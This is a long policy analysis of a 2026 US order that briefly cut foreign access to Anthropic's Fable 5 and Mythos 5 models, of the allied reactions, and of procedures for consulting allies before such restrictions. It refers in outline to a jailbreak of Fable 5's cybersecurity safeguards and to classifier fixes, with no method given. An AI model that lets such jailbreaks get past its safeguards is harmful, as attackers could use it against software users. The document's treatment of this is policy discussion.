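According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), US restrictions on frontier models "would have come eventually", but few people expected sudden export controls.

Kerry (2026) notes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the administration had focused on exporting the American AI "stack", the whole set of technologies from chips to applications. Foreign companies that believed this official policy had reason to expect more access rather than a restriction.

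Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, contrasts the order with export controls on chips, which she says are generally announced in advance so that businesses can plan. That is true of the AI Diffusion Rule but not of the letters to Nvidia in 2022 and 2025, which took effect immediately. Anyone who had followed those letters knew that the Commerce Department could act without notice. They had less reason to expect the department to treat answering a prompt as an export, since its published opinions suggested otherwise.

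Foreign users could therefore have foreseen the general risk, but not the date, the products or the legal method. Another order would surprise them less. RUSI suggested that this order might be only "the tip of the spear", and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Surprise compared with exclusion

Most of the recorded complaints from allied governments were not about surprise. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, who said the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the "differential treatment" of users outside the United States. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by European Cloud (2026), said Europeans had always known that they depended on American technology but had never quite felt what it was like to face the kill switch. A month's notice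 would not have fixed the unfairness Renda described or the dependence Wachter described.

The AI Diffusion Rule is a rough comparison. It had published criteria and gave months of notice, yet the EU objected to unequal treatment much as it did in June 2026. One rule that officials never enforced is weak evidence, but it suggests that unequal treatment can offend allies even when they have advance notice.

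Surprise matters more to customers. CEPA stresses that there was "no warning or transition period". With a month to prepare, a company could have tested another model and moved its work. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that world leaders worried about "arbitrary" US rules cutting off projects. A rule announced in advance can still be arbitrary, but customers can plan for it much more easily.

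Some accounts exaggerate the disruption. European Cloud cites a statement by the security company ESET that critical systems across Europe "just… stopped" overnight. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, and customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models.

Allies' trust that the restriction was imposed in good faith depended more on evidence than on timing. Macron accepted that the models could be dangerous, while the French deputy Xavier Albertini called the security concern a pretext. Even with months of notice, allies could not have judged who was right without seeing the test results.

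### Doubts that began before June

After Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, the German digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 329 technology companies. 79 per cent said the result had "weakened or destroyed" trust in the United States, according to heise online's *Bitkom survey*. Axios traces some of the friction over AI to Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, after which Washington repeatedly criticised the EU for putting safety ahead of innovation.

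A more recent survey, Bitkom's *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), found that 64 per cent of German companies using cloud services felt forced by US government policy to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. It was published on 17 June, five days after Lutnick's letter, but the interviews took place between 30 March and 17 May, so the order cannot explain any of the increase.

The same survey found that 85 per cent of companies thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers, up from 78 per cent. The share willing to accept drawbacks such as higher prices or fewer functions for a protected German cloud rose from 27 to 37 per cent. Trust in supply was therefore already falling before anyone outside Anthropic had used Fable 5.

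There seems to be no survey that put the same question to the same companies shortly before and after 12 June, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of the order.

### Government money and purchases

Ministers linked several plans to the order, but its timing rules it out as the origin of some of them.

| Plan | Amount | Timing | Link to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technology sovereignty package | No single figure | Early June, before the order | It could only add support for an existing plan |
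| British sovereign AI fund | £500 million | Before the order | The AI minister cited the order when calling for sovereign capability |
| French funding for AI research, infrastructure and companies | €650 million | Announcement in June, during the restriction | The finance minister mentioned it when answering a question about the order |
| ChapsVision to replace Palantir at France's domestic intelligence agency | Not public | Announcement in June | The finance minister mentioned it in the same debate |

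Only the French money is both new and explicitly linked to the episode. Officials had probably been preparing a programme of that size before 12 June, and it is unclear how much they have spent since. The order may have changed when they announced the programme or how they explained it.

The change of supplier at the French intelligence agency is also weak evidence that the restriction damaged trust. Palantir sells data-analysis software, which the order did not affect, and intelligence agencies rarely choose a new supplier within days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also replaced Palantir with a European company. The two decisions fit a general wish to depend less on American suppliers, but they do not show that the restriction on Fable 5 caused that wish.

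European suppliers do not always rely solely on European AI, either. ChapsVision is one of several companies that use American and Chinese models alongside European ones, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

European officials went on seeking American models while they planned their own. In July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that, according to the German Marshall Fund, aims to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would also leave most American suppliers in the market. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Raconteur that the act directly affects only public-sector purchases, and that foreign cloud companies could almost always still sell to governments if they proved that European interests were protected.

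### What companies did

German companies that used AI were more likely to use the main American tools in summer 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that the order did not badly damage trust in supply there. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) surveyed 603 companies between 6 July and 16 August, soon after Fable 5 returned. Among those that used AI, 76 per cent used ChatGPT, up from 70 per cent in 2025. Microsoft Copilot rose from 28 to 35 per cent and Google's Gemini from 22 to 28 per cent.

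Hardly any had turned to the alternatives. Two per cent used DeepSeek and 1 per cent used Alibaba's Qwen. None reported using Mistral, the leading European developer.

These figures are limited evidence. A comparison with 2025 would not reveal a brief dip in June or slower growth since. Only 3 per cent of the companies used Anthropic's Claude, so very few had lost anything themselves. Companies also often keep buying from suppliers they would rather avoid. In Bitkom's spring survey, 71 per cent bought American cloud services but only 8 per cent preferred an American provider, and 43 per cent saw no equivalent European alternative.

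The German economic research institute ifo surveyed 5,600 companies about this dependence in July. According to European Cloud's account, 88 per cent used American cloud services, software or AI, but only 32 per cent considered their dependence very risky. Of those aware of the risks, 42 per cent planned no countermeasures. The companies that did act mostly chose cheap steps, such as switching to a European or open-source product.

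German companies still sounded distrustful in autumn. Just before the US midterm elections, Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026) reported that 59 per cent doubted the reliability of the United States. Three days later, Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reported that 96 per cent would prefer AI from Germany and that support for American AI was falling. The June order may have contributed to both results. But the 59 per cent were judging the United States as a whole, and 91 per cent of companies had already said in spring that they would prefer a German cloud provider.

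Companies that adopted Chinese models often cited cost rather than the restriction. In *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, Kitson (2026) reports that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money. Coinbase and Shopify also used Chinese open-weight models to cut costs. Lindy and Coinbase are American and had less to fear from an order against foreigners, so their choices are weak evidence about allied trust. Shopify is Canadian and had more reason to worry, but nothing links its choice to the order.

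Two large European manufacturers, Siemens and Renault, use models from several countries, which Raconteur points out makes them less vulnerable to a kill switch. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen as well as several American and European models, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. Neither company is reported to have adopted this mix because of the order, and a business might use several models simply because each is good at different tasks. There do not appear to be any figures for customers moving to Canadian models.

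### Cooperation on AI safety

Foreign testers lost access to American models. The order shut out the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and ended an arrangement, negotiated in early June, for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos 5. ENISA began testing the model only after months of talks, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

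The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. No export control was in force at the time. TNW describes this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic has not explained its decision, and nobody has shown that the June order or pressure from Washington led to it.

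The loss also affects the United States, because both governments will have less evidence about models if AISI tests fewer of them. In April AISI found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

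However, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A British government spokesperson cited this in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic. Mythos 5.1, which AISI reportedly could not test before launch, may be an exception.

These cases do not fit the argument that foreign distrust reduces cooperation. AISI and ENISA wanted to test the models, and the American side withheld them. Chatham House lists distrust of the partnerships needed to develop and deploy AI among the forces behind US policy, so some of the distrust may be Washington's. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, which could make foreign testing look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

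#### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, with the order still in force, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies jointly issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. In the statement, six senior officials warned that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Two of the six were American, including the head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The officials told business leaders to repair software faster, limit access to their systems and use AI in their own defence.

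Allied officials signed an American-backed assessment of the danger ten days after an order based on a similar concern, which is good evidence that these agencies still trusted their American colleagues' good faith. They may have agreed on the text before 12 June, but they could have delayed publication if the order had made them doubt those colleagues.

It is weaker evidence about supply and fairness, because the officials did not mention the order or access to models. They urged organisations to use AI to find flaws at a time when no allied organisation outside the United States could use Mythos 5. France and Germany do not belong to the Five Eyes, so their agencies' views may differ.

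The German Marshall Fund article, which covers more of Europe, concludes that trust between European and American cyber professionals "remained robust" because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. This is one author's judgement, not a survey result. The article also reports that leading experts thought the order had pushed allies away. Both can be true, since a French analyst may trust a colleague at the NSA but not the Commerce Department.

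British and American officials also continued to work together on testing. In July they published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 from the test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

#### Pax Silica

The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain effort, in the last full week of June, while the order still kept European organisations from using either model. Governments that had lost all trust in American fairness would probably have waited at least until the order ended.

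But governments may have joined Pax Silica for reasons other than confidence in Washington. Europe needs chips and minerals regardless of who can use Mythos 5, and membership in an American-led group may give it some influence. Governments had presumably been discussing membership before 12 June. Their decision to join is therefore better evidence that they still saw cooperation as useful than that they trusted Washington to treat them fairly.

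The evidence so far does not show that distrust among allies has reduced cooperation on safety. No allied government is known to have stopped sharing safety information or left a joint test because of the order. Chatham House argues that America's unpredictability creates barriers to international monitoring and emergency communication. That may prove right, and officials could also become less candid in ways outsiders would not see.

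### What consultation could have changed

Even if Lutnick had contacted allied governments on 11 June, shown their experts Amazon's report and issued the same order the next day, customers would still have lost Fable 5 overnight. Those governments would have had to keep the plan secret. Customers had to rush to replace the model because there was no public notice.

Most of the push for sovereign AI would also have followed even if Washington had consulted Europeans first. The order reminded them that Washington could switch off a model they used, and consultation would not have changed that or removed their resentment at being shut out. Raising concerns in advance had not put most EU countries in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule.

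Consultation could have made the biggest difference to safety testing. Before Lutnick signed the letter, British officials could have pointed out that AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards and asked him to exempt its staff. He might have refused, but the exemptions in his second letter show he could have agreed. The Commerce Department could then have asked AISI to help assess the jailbreak.

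Consultation might also have helped trust in good faith. If allied experts had read the report and agreed that it was serious, their governments could have vouched for the order, and the claim that security was a pretext would have been less convincing. If they had found the evidence thin, as the independent researcher Katie Moussouris did, consultation could have exposed the disagreement, and Lutnick would have had to change the order or impose it knowing that allies doubted the reason for it.

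Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, which probably did more for trust in supply than a day of consultation would have. Customers got Fable 5 back before most had finished moving elsewhere. But Lutnick kept the power to restrict it again, and Chatham House warned that the repeated policy changes sent confusing signals to markets.

For governments worried mainly about supply, a University of Surrey summary of a paper on the episode recommends access guarantees negotiated between states rather than in commercial contracts. A guarantee would limit when Washington could cut off an ally, while a duty to consult would only require it to talk to the ally first.

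## Designs for consulting before a restriction

A duty to consult allies is of little use if the consultation comes too late to change the decision. Between August and November 2026, several governments agreed to or proposed closer cooperation on frontier models, but none of their texts requires a state to consult others before cutting off their access. Older rules on trade and data protection are better templates because they let a government act immediately in an emergency but still make it answer to others afterwards.

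### Informing, consulting and seeking consent

A state can involve other states in a decision to different degrees:

- informing: it tells them what it has decided or is about to do;
- consulting: it asks for their views while it can still change the plan, and considers the answers before deciding;
- seeking consent: it does not act unless they agree.

If a US official had telephoned Downing Street at 5 pm on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was ready to send, the call would have informed Britain rather than consulted it, even if the official had asked for comments. Calling the day before to share the evidence and ask about exempting British safety testers would have been consultation, though Lutnick could still have refused the exemption. Britain would have had a veto if Lutnick had needed its signature.

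A communication channel does not oblige a government to use it before imposing a restriction. Allies could use the White House's "open line of communication", as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, to complain once the models were off, but nobody in Washington had to contact them beforehand.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government seriously considered the views it heard or consulted only as a formality. One sign is whether it must reply in writing to the objections it rejects.

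### What governments agreed in 2026

The G7 had no rule on the subject when the June order came. Its digital ministers had met in Paris two weeks earlier, on 29 May. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they planned talks on making countries' assessments of AI risk easier to compare. They did not mention cutting off access to models, so the order broke no promise in the declaration.

#### Texts the United States took part in

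The home affairs and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models". The phrase comes in a sentence about working with industry, so it probably means that developers should give government agencies and defenders new models promptly. The ministers did not promise to keep that access in place, which allies would need as protection against another restriction like the one in June.

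They also discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". This is the nearest the five countries have come to shared criteria. The ministers did not publish a list of these characteristics or say when they would. With such a list, a British bank could see which of its models might be restricted next. The ministers also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. These exercises could be a good place to practise consulting each other.

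The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier models again at an online meeting on 20 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* that the French chair's statement afterwards called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The statement also mentioned the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious and fast-moving developments. Such a group could have dealt with the events of 12 June, but the ministers did not decide to create it. A chair's statement is also usually the host's account of a meeting, and commits the other members to less than a declaration they have all adopted.

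The high-level group would have to connect four existing G7 channels, one each for digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial regulators and foreign ministries. None is described as a forum for export-control officials, who issued the June order. The Five Country communiqué has the same weakness because home affairs ministers signed it, and an American minister can sincerely promise cooperation in Sydney without knowing what the Commerce Department is planning.

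#### Agreements among other governments

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share more information on the risks of frontier models, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. Those channels could carry a confidential warning about a restriction, but neither government can switch off an American model. The partnership could help both governments respond to a warning from Washington, since they could use their own test results to support any objection.

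On 9 November, France brought together nine governments and nine companies to sign a broader text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories agreed that a "predictable regulatory framework" is needed and promised to share timely information on serious incidents and on "material precursor signals of serious harm", including between governments. Amazon's jailbreak report might have counted as such a signal.

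The declaration covers warnings about dangers but does not mention restrictions on access. A government could send its allies the jailbreak report on Thursday and still surprise them with a ban on Friday. The signatories also saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings about dangers, but left the mechanism's scope open.

The United States did not sign the declaration, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did. The companies also promised to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, which makes a cut-off easier to carry out. The declaration does not limit when a government may order one. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

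Britain wants a wider agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
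- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these covers a government withdrawing a model from other countries, and a government could cite the last as a reason to do so. But the text is not yet final. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is to publish proposed standards, which could include a rule on giving notice.

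The G20 includes both producer states, the United States and China, as well as India and Brazil, so it is the best forum for a general rule, although agreement would probably be hardest to reach there. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of Washington and Beijing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

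#### Proposals for new bodies and channels

Canada has suggested a permanent institution, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the proposed board to the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their work. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, so a board modeled on it would also depend on persuasion. It could still give allies a shared view of a model's dangers before anyone relied on it.

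Speakers at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September focused on sharing and verifying information. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify the results. In July, Chatham House had listed "emergency backchannels" among the minimum requirements of global governance but did not describe how they would work.

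Some of the more detailed proposals from researchers go beyond consultation. Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States and its allies agree in advance on when Washington may restrict access, and the University of Surrey summary recommends guarantees between states. The Emirati minister Omran Sharaf also asked for more than consultation when he told Axios that controls should be "synchronized", because states can only synchronise controls that each of them accepts.

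No published proposal appears to specify which governments must be told about a planned cut-off, how many hours beforehand, and what reply they can expect to their comments.

| Text or proposal | American involvement | What it offers other states |
|---|---|---|
| G7 digital declaration, May | Took part | Informing: talks on comparing risk assessments |
| Five Country communiqué, August | Took part | Informing: discussion of models that need scrutiny, lessons from exercises |
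| Technology stability board, September | Canada raised it with the G7 | Possibly consulting, about a model before its release |
| G7 chair's statement, October | Took part | Informing; possibly consulting if members create the high-level group |
| UK–Canada partnership, October | None | Informing, with consulting possible on joint tests |
| Paris Declaration, November | Did not sign | Informing: early warning of dangers |
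| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Not settled | Informing: disclosure of risks and incidents |

### Rules in other fields

#### Urgent product rules at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules for products, such as safety requirements for toys. Article 2.9 applies when a government plans a rule that does not follow an international standard and may significantly affect trade. The government must notify other members while it can still amend the draft. It must also give them reasonable time to comment, discuss the comments if asked, and take the results into account. The committee that oversees the agreement recommends at least 60 days for comments.

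Article 2.10 lets a government facing an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security omit any of those steps as it finds necessary. When it adopts the rule, it must immediately tell other members which products the rule covers, what the rule is for and what the urgent problem is. It must still accept comments afterwards, discuss them on request and take them into account. Another article lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

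A member that breaks these rules may face a complaint, a ruling and eventually trade retaliation, but an 18-day restriction would end long before such a case began. The United States banned clove cigarettes in 2009 and gave exporters three months before the ban took effect. After Indonesia complained, the judges found, among other breaches, that the United States had failed to notify members properly and should normally have allowed at least six months. The two countries settled in 2014, and the ban stayed in place.

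#### Urgent measures under EU data protection law

European regulators normally have to coordinate when they investigate a company that operates in several countries. Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets one of them act alone in exceptional circumstances, if there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. Any measure it takes applies only on its own territory and can last no more than three months. The regulator must send the measure and its reasons "without delay" to the other regulators concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission.

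A regulator that wants a lasting measure can ask the board for an urgent decision, which the board makes by simple majority within two weeks. The measure lapses if nobody makes it permanent, and the company can challenge it in court.

Two cases against Meta, formerly Facebook, show that the board can either reject or support a national regulator's case. In May 2021 the Hamburg regulator barred Facebook for three months from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes. In July the board found that Hamburg had not shown enough urgency or proved a breach, and refused to order final measures. In July 2023 the Norwegian regulator banned Meta from running behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram without users' consent. That October the board sided with Norway and told the lead regulator, in Ireland, to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

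Once the three months are nearly over, the procedure is stronger than consultation, since other regulators have a vote. This works because the regulators apply the same law and accept the authority of the same board. The United States and its allies have no such shared body for AI models.

#### Export denials under the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members report some of their licensing decisions to each other. A member that refuses a licence for an item on the group's sensitive list should tell the others, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. Members should also report, within the same limits, when they approve a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years.

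Under this arrangement, a member informs the others after the fact. The others do not have to refuse similar sales, since each decides on its own exports. The information is confidential, which encourages governments to share it. A member that reports late or not at all faces no court or penalty.

None of the three systems would have applied to the June order. Fable 5 was a hosted service rather than a product subject to technical rules, was not on the Wassenaar lists, and had not been the subject of a data protection complaint. But a rule for AI models could combine the trade agreement's immediate notice with reasons, EU law's automatic expiry and Wassenaar's confidentiality.

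### An illustration: the June facts with a short clock

The following procedure is invented, and no government has proposed it. Its timeline starts at 1 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic says officials first asked it to take down its models. In the table, "the department" is the US Commerce Department, and CAISI is its testing centre.

| Time on the clock | What would happen | What happened in June |
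|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (Friday, 3 pm) | The department gives Anthropic the evidence and orders a temporary limit on the risky ability | Officials demanded both models' withdrawal within 90 minutes; Anthropic says it heard only verbal evidence |
| 6 hours (Friday, 7 pm) | Partner governments receive a confidential notice | No ally is known to have had a warning |
| 24 hours (Saturday, 1 pm) | CAISI finishes testing the limit; if it fails, the department can suspend the model | Both models had been off since about 10 pm on Friday |
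| 72 hours (Monday, 1 pm) | Partners send comments; the department publishes its reasons | Anthropic's staff met officials in Washington |
| 14 days (26 June) | The order expires unless a review supports renewal; partners get written replies | Lutnick let listed US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 28 days (10 July) | A renewed order expires and any further restriction needs a new legal basis | Lutnick had withdrawn everything on 30 June |

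#### The temporary limit

Anthropic could have widened Fable 5's existing classifiers to cover any request to read code and fix its flaws, the form the jailbreak took. The older Opus 4.8 would have answered those requests, and Fable 5 would have continued to handle others, such as translating letters and summarising contracts.

A limit on one of the model's abilities would have applied to everyone, so Anthropic would not have had to check nationality. The June order barred foreign engineers from the model just when the company needed people to repair it, whereas a limit on the ability would have let them work. CEPA calls the order unworkable because Anthropic would have had to dismiss its foreign employees, but that is an exaggeration, since the company could have ended their access and kept employing them.

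Anthropic may not have been able to widen the classifiers by Saturday. Its improved classifier was ready only by 30 June, and even that one blocks some harmless requests. A cruder filter would have blocked far more, so programmers would have had a noticeably worse service for two weeks. Attackers might also have found wording that the cruder filter missed. The illustration therefore includes a test after 24 hours and allows a full suspension if the filter fails.

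Mythos 5 needs different treatment because Anthropic had lifted the relevant safeguards for its trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing they didn't already have. Officials worried about foreign spies could have stopped new organisations from joining and asked Anthropic to check the existing ones, without cutting off a bank that was still repairing its systems.

#### The notice to partners

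The notice could fit on a page. The restricting government would name the model, the type of danger, the measure and its expiry date, but leave out the prompts. It would also ask whether the partner had evidence of its own or users who needed an exemption.

A message sent at 7 pm on a Friday in Washington would arrive at midnight in London and 8 am on Saturday in Tokyo, so partners would need duty officers for AI who could reach a technical expert at the weekend. Many countries already have such officers for cyberattacks. AISI could have given a useful answer by Monday, because its staff already knew Fable 5's safeguards.

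#### What would have changed

If the filter had passed its test, a hospital in Leeds could have kept using Fable 5 for most of its work. Allied testers could have examined the jailbreak over the weekend, and their governments could have said by Monday whether the evidence convinced them. The public would have had a written reason for the restriction and an end date within three days.

The expiry date might not have shortened the episode much. Anthropic might not have finished its new classifier by day 14, so officials would probably have renewed the order. But they would have had to explain why and reply to any ally that disagreed.

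Customers would still have had no warning. A programmer in Toronto would have noticed on Friday night or Saturday that Fable 5 had become worse at fixing code. Anthropic and the government would still have disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, because they had no common scale for measuring it. The United States would still have made the decision alone. If the filter had failed on Saturday, everyone would have lost the model much as they did in June.

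#### Consulting before the launch

Consultation would be calmer before a model's release. RUSI describes the voluntary preview under the executive order of 2 June as exclusive to the US government. If officials invited a few allied testers, most of the argument about safeguards could happen before any customer depended on the model. The testers would not have caught what Amazon found after launch, but they would have known Fable 5 well by then and needed less time to judge the report.

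### Objections to consulting other states

#### Delay

Because attackers can use a jailbreak within minutes and a foreign ministry can take weeks to agree on a letter, the government in the illustration does not wait for an ally's reply before acting to contain the danger. It imposes the limit first, and later comments can only change or end that limit.

Consulting first could still give attackers up to 15 more hours to exploit a faulty filter. In June both models were off about nine hours after the first demand, while the illustration gives CAISI until the twenty-fourth hour to find out whether the filter works. The same officials would also have to write to partners during a busy afternoon. If they had evidence of an attack in progress, they would be right to switch the model off immediately and send the notice with the order, as the trade agreement allows for urgent product rules.

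Comments that arrive after a ban are less likely to change it, because ministers dislike reversing a decision they have just defended in public. A two-week expiry date helps because officials have to decide again when it arrives, and letting an order lapse is less embarrassing than withdrawing it.

#### Leaks

Each government that receives a notice could leak it. The notice should therefore omit the jailbreak method, including the prompts, which an ally's spies might also want to use before anyone fixes the weakness. Even without the method, attackers would know where to look if they learned that Fable 5 has a serious weakness in cybersecurity. Officials can reduce this danger by sending the notice after the temporary limit is in place.

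A less obvious problem is that someone who heard of a ban before the public did could have made money from it in the markets. Anthropic had just filed plans to list its shares, and Amazon and Google, both large investors in the company, were already listed. The illustrated notice goes out at 7 pm on a Friday, after the main trading session in New York, but the partners' comments are due on Monday at 1 pm, when markets are open. The department would do better to announce the limit publicly over the weekend.

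Governments already share secrets of this kind. Wassenaar members exchange confidential reports on refused licences, and Britain and Canada have agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports on AI. These systems work best with few members, so the need for secrecy makes it harder to include more countries.

#### Hidden vetoes

American officials may fear that a duty to consult will turn into a duty to obtain agreement. An ally could keep asking for more evidence until the deadline had passed, or offer its support in exchange for lower tariffs. Western countries required consent in COCOM, the committee that coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries during the Cold War, where a single member could block another's request for an exception. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM, lets each member make its own export decisions but still changes its control lists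 by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions.

A fixed deadline removes most of this power. If a partner has not replied after 72 hours, the department treats it as having no comment. If a partner objects, the department answers in writing but does not delay the restriction.

A right this weak could easily become a formality, as the EU found with the AI Diffusion Rule. A written answer would not have moved Poland into the top tier, but it would have shown whether officials had a reason for treating Poland differently from Germany. Some political pressure would also remain, as it should. If seven allied testing institutes reported that a jailbreak was harmless, the department could still go ahead with the restriction, but it would be awkward to do so.

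#### India, Brazil and others outside the G7

A consultation procedure limited to close allies leaves out most of the people who use the models. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Brazil, India and Kenya among the countries invited to the G7's digital meeting in May. 春夏冬 reports that the G7 invited those three again in October, along with Egypt and South Korea, but only for the discussion on protecting children online. The members discussed the security of frontier models among themselves and with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

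Other forums include different countries. India belongs to Wassenaar, while Brazil and China do not. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but India, Brazil and Germany did not. The choice of forum therefore determines which countries hear about a restriction first, and this often depends more on old alliances than on who uses the model.

It would be better to start by asking who would lose access. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. Before restricting a model released to so few institutions, the department could notify the governments of the countries where they are. Fable 5 was on general sale, so a similar notification list would be much longer and could not stay secret.

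The department could deal with this by consulting a small group in confidence and informing every affected government when it announces the measure. India and Brazil would get the reasons and the expiry date at the same time as the public, and could send comments before the review on day 14. They would still be worse off than Britain. If they had institutes that could test models and protect secrets, the department would have no good reason to keep them out of the small group.

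Leaving countries out of consultations may also help American companies' competitors. The German Marshall Fund article reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so other countries have an alternative that American controls cannot restrict. China is also a difficult case for any duty to notify. Officials who feared that Chinese military intelligence would obtain Mythos 5 could hardly send Beijing an early description of the model's weaknesses. But a general rule would also apply when China restricts its own models, and Indian or Brazilian users of those models would want notice from Beijing.

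#### Whether a state would comply

Governments tend to set international procedures aside when they believe their security is at stake. In December 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US trade representative's office replied that the country would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no judges to hear the case, partly because the United States had blocked their appointment.

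The June order is also discouraging. Commerce officials went ahead with it without even an interagency review, so they would have been tempted to skip a duty to consult Ottawa too, and a promise in a communiqué would probably not have stopped them.

A rule in American law would have a better chance. Congress could provide that a restriction on a hosted model ends after 14 days unless the department has notified partners, published reasons and completed a review. If officials ignored the procedure, their order would expire, and an affected American customer could ask a judge to confirm that it had. Foreign governments would not need to win a case. The Norwegian and Hamburg measures against Meta worked this way, since both regulators knew their bans would expire after three months.

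Allies could also make their cooperation in other areas conditional on prior consultation. Park describes how the Biden administration coordinated closely with allies on a narrow set of AI technologies, because controls on chips depend on suppliers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those governments could agree to further limits on their own exporters if Washington accepted a duty to consult them before restricting access to models. Japan has more to offer in such a deal than Canada, and neither Kenya nor Brazil makes the chipmaking machines that Washington wants to keep from China.

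The United States, the government the G7 would be trying to bind, takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. It will then have a large say in whether the high-level group from October's statement stays on the agenda.
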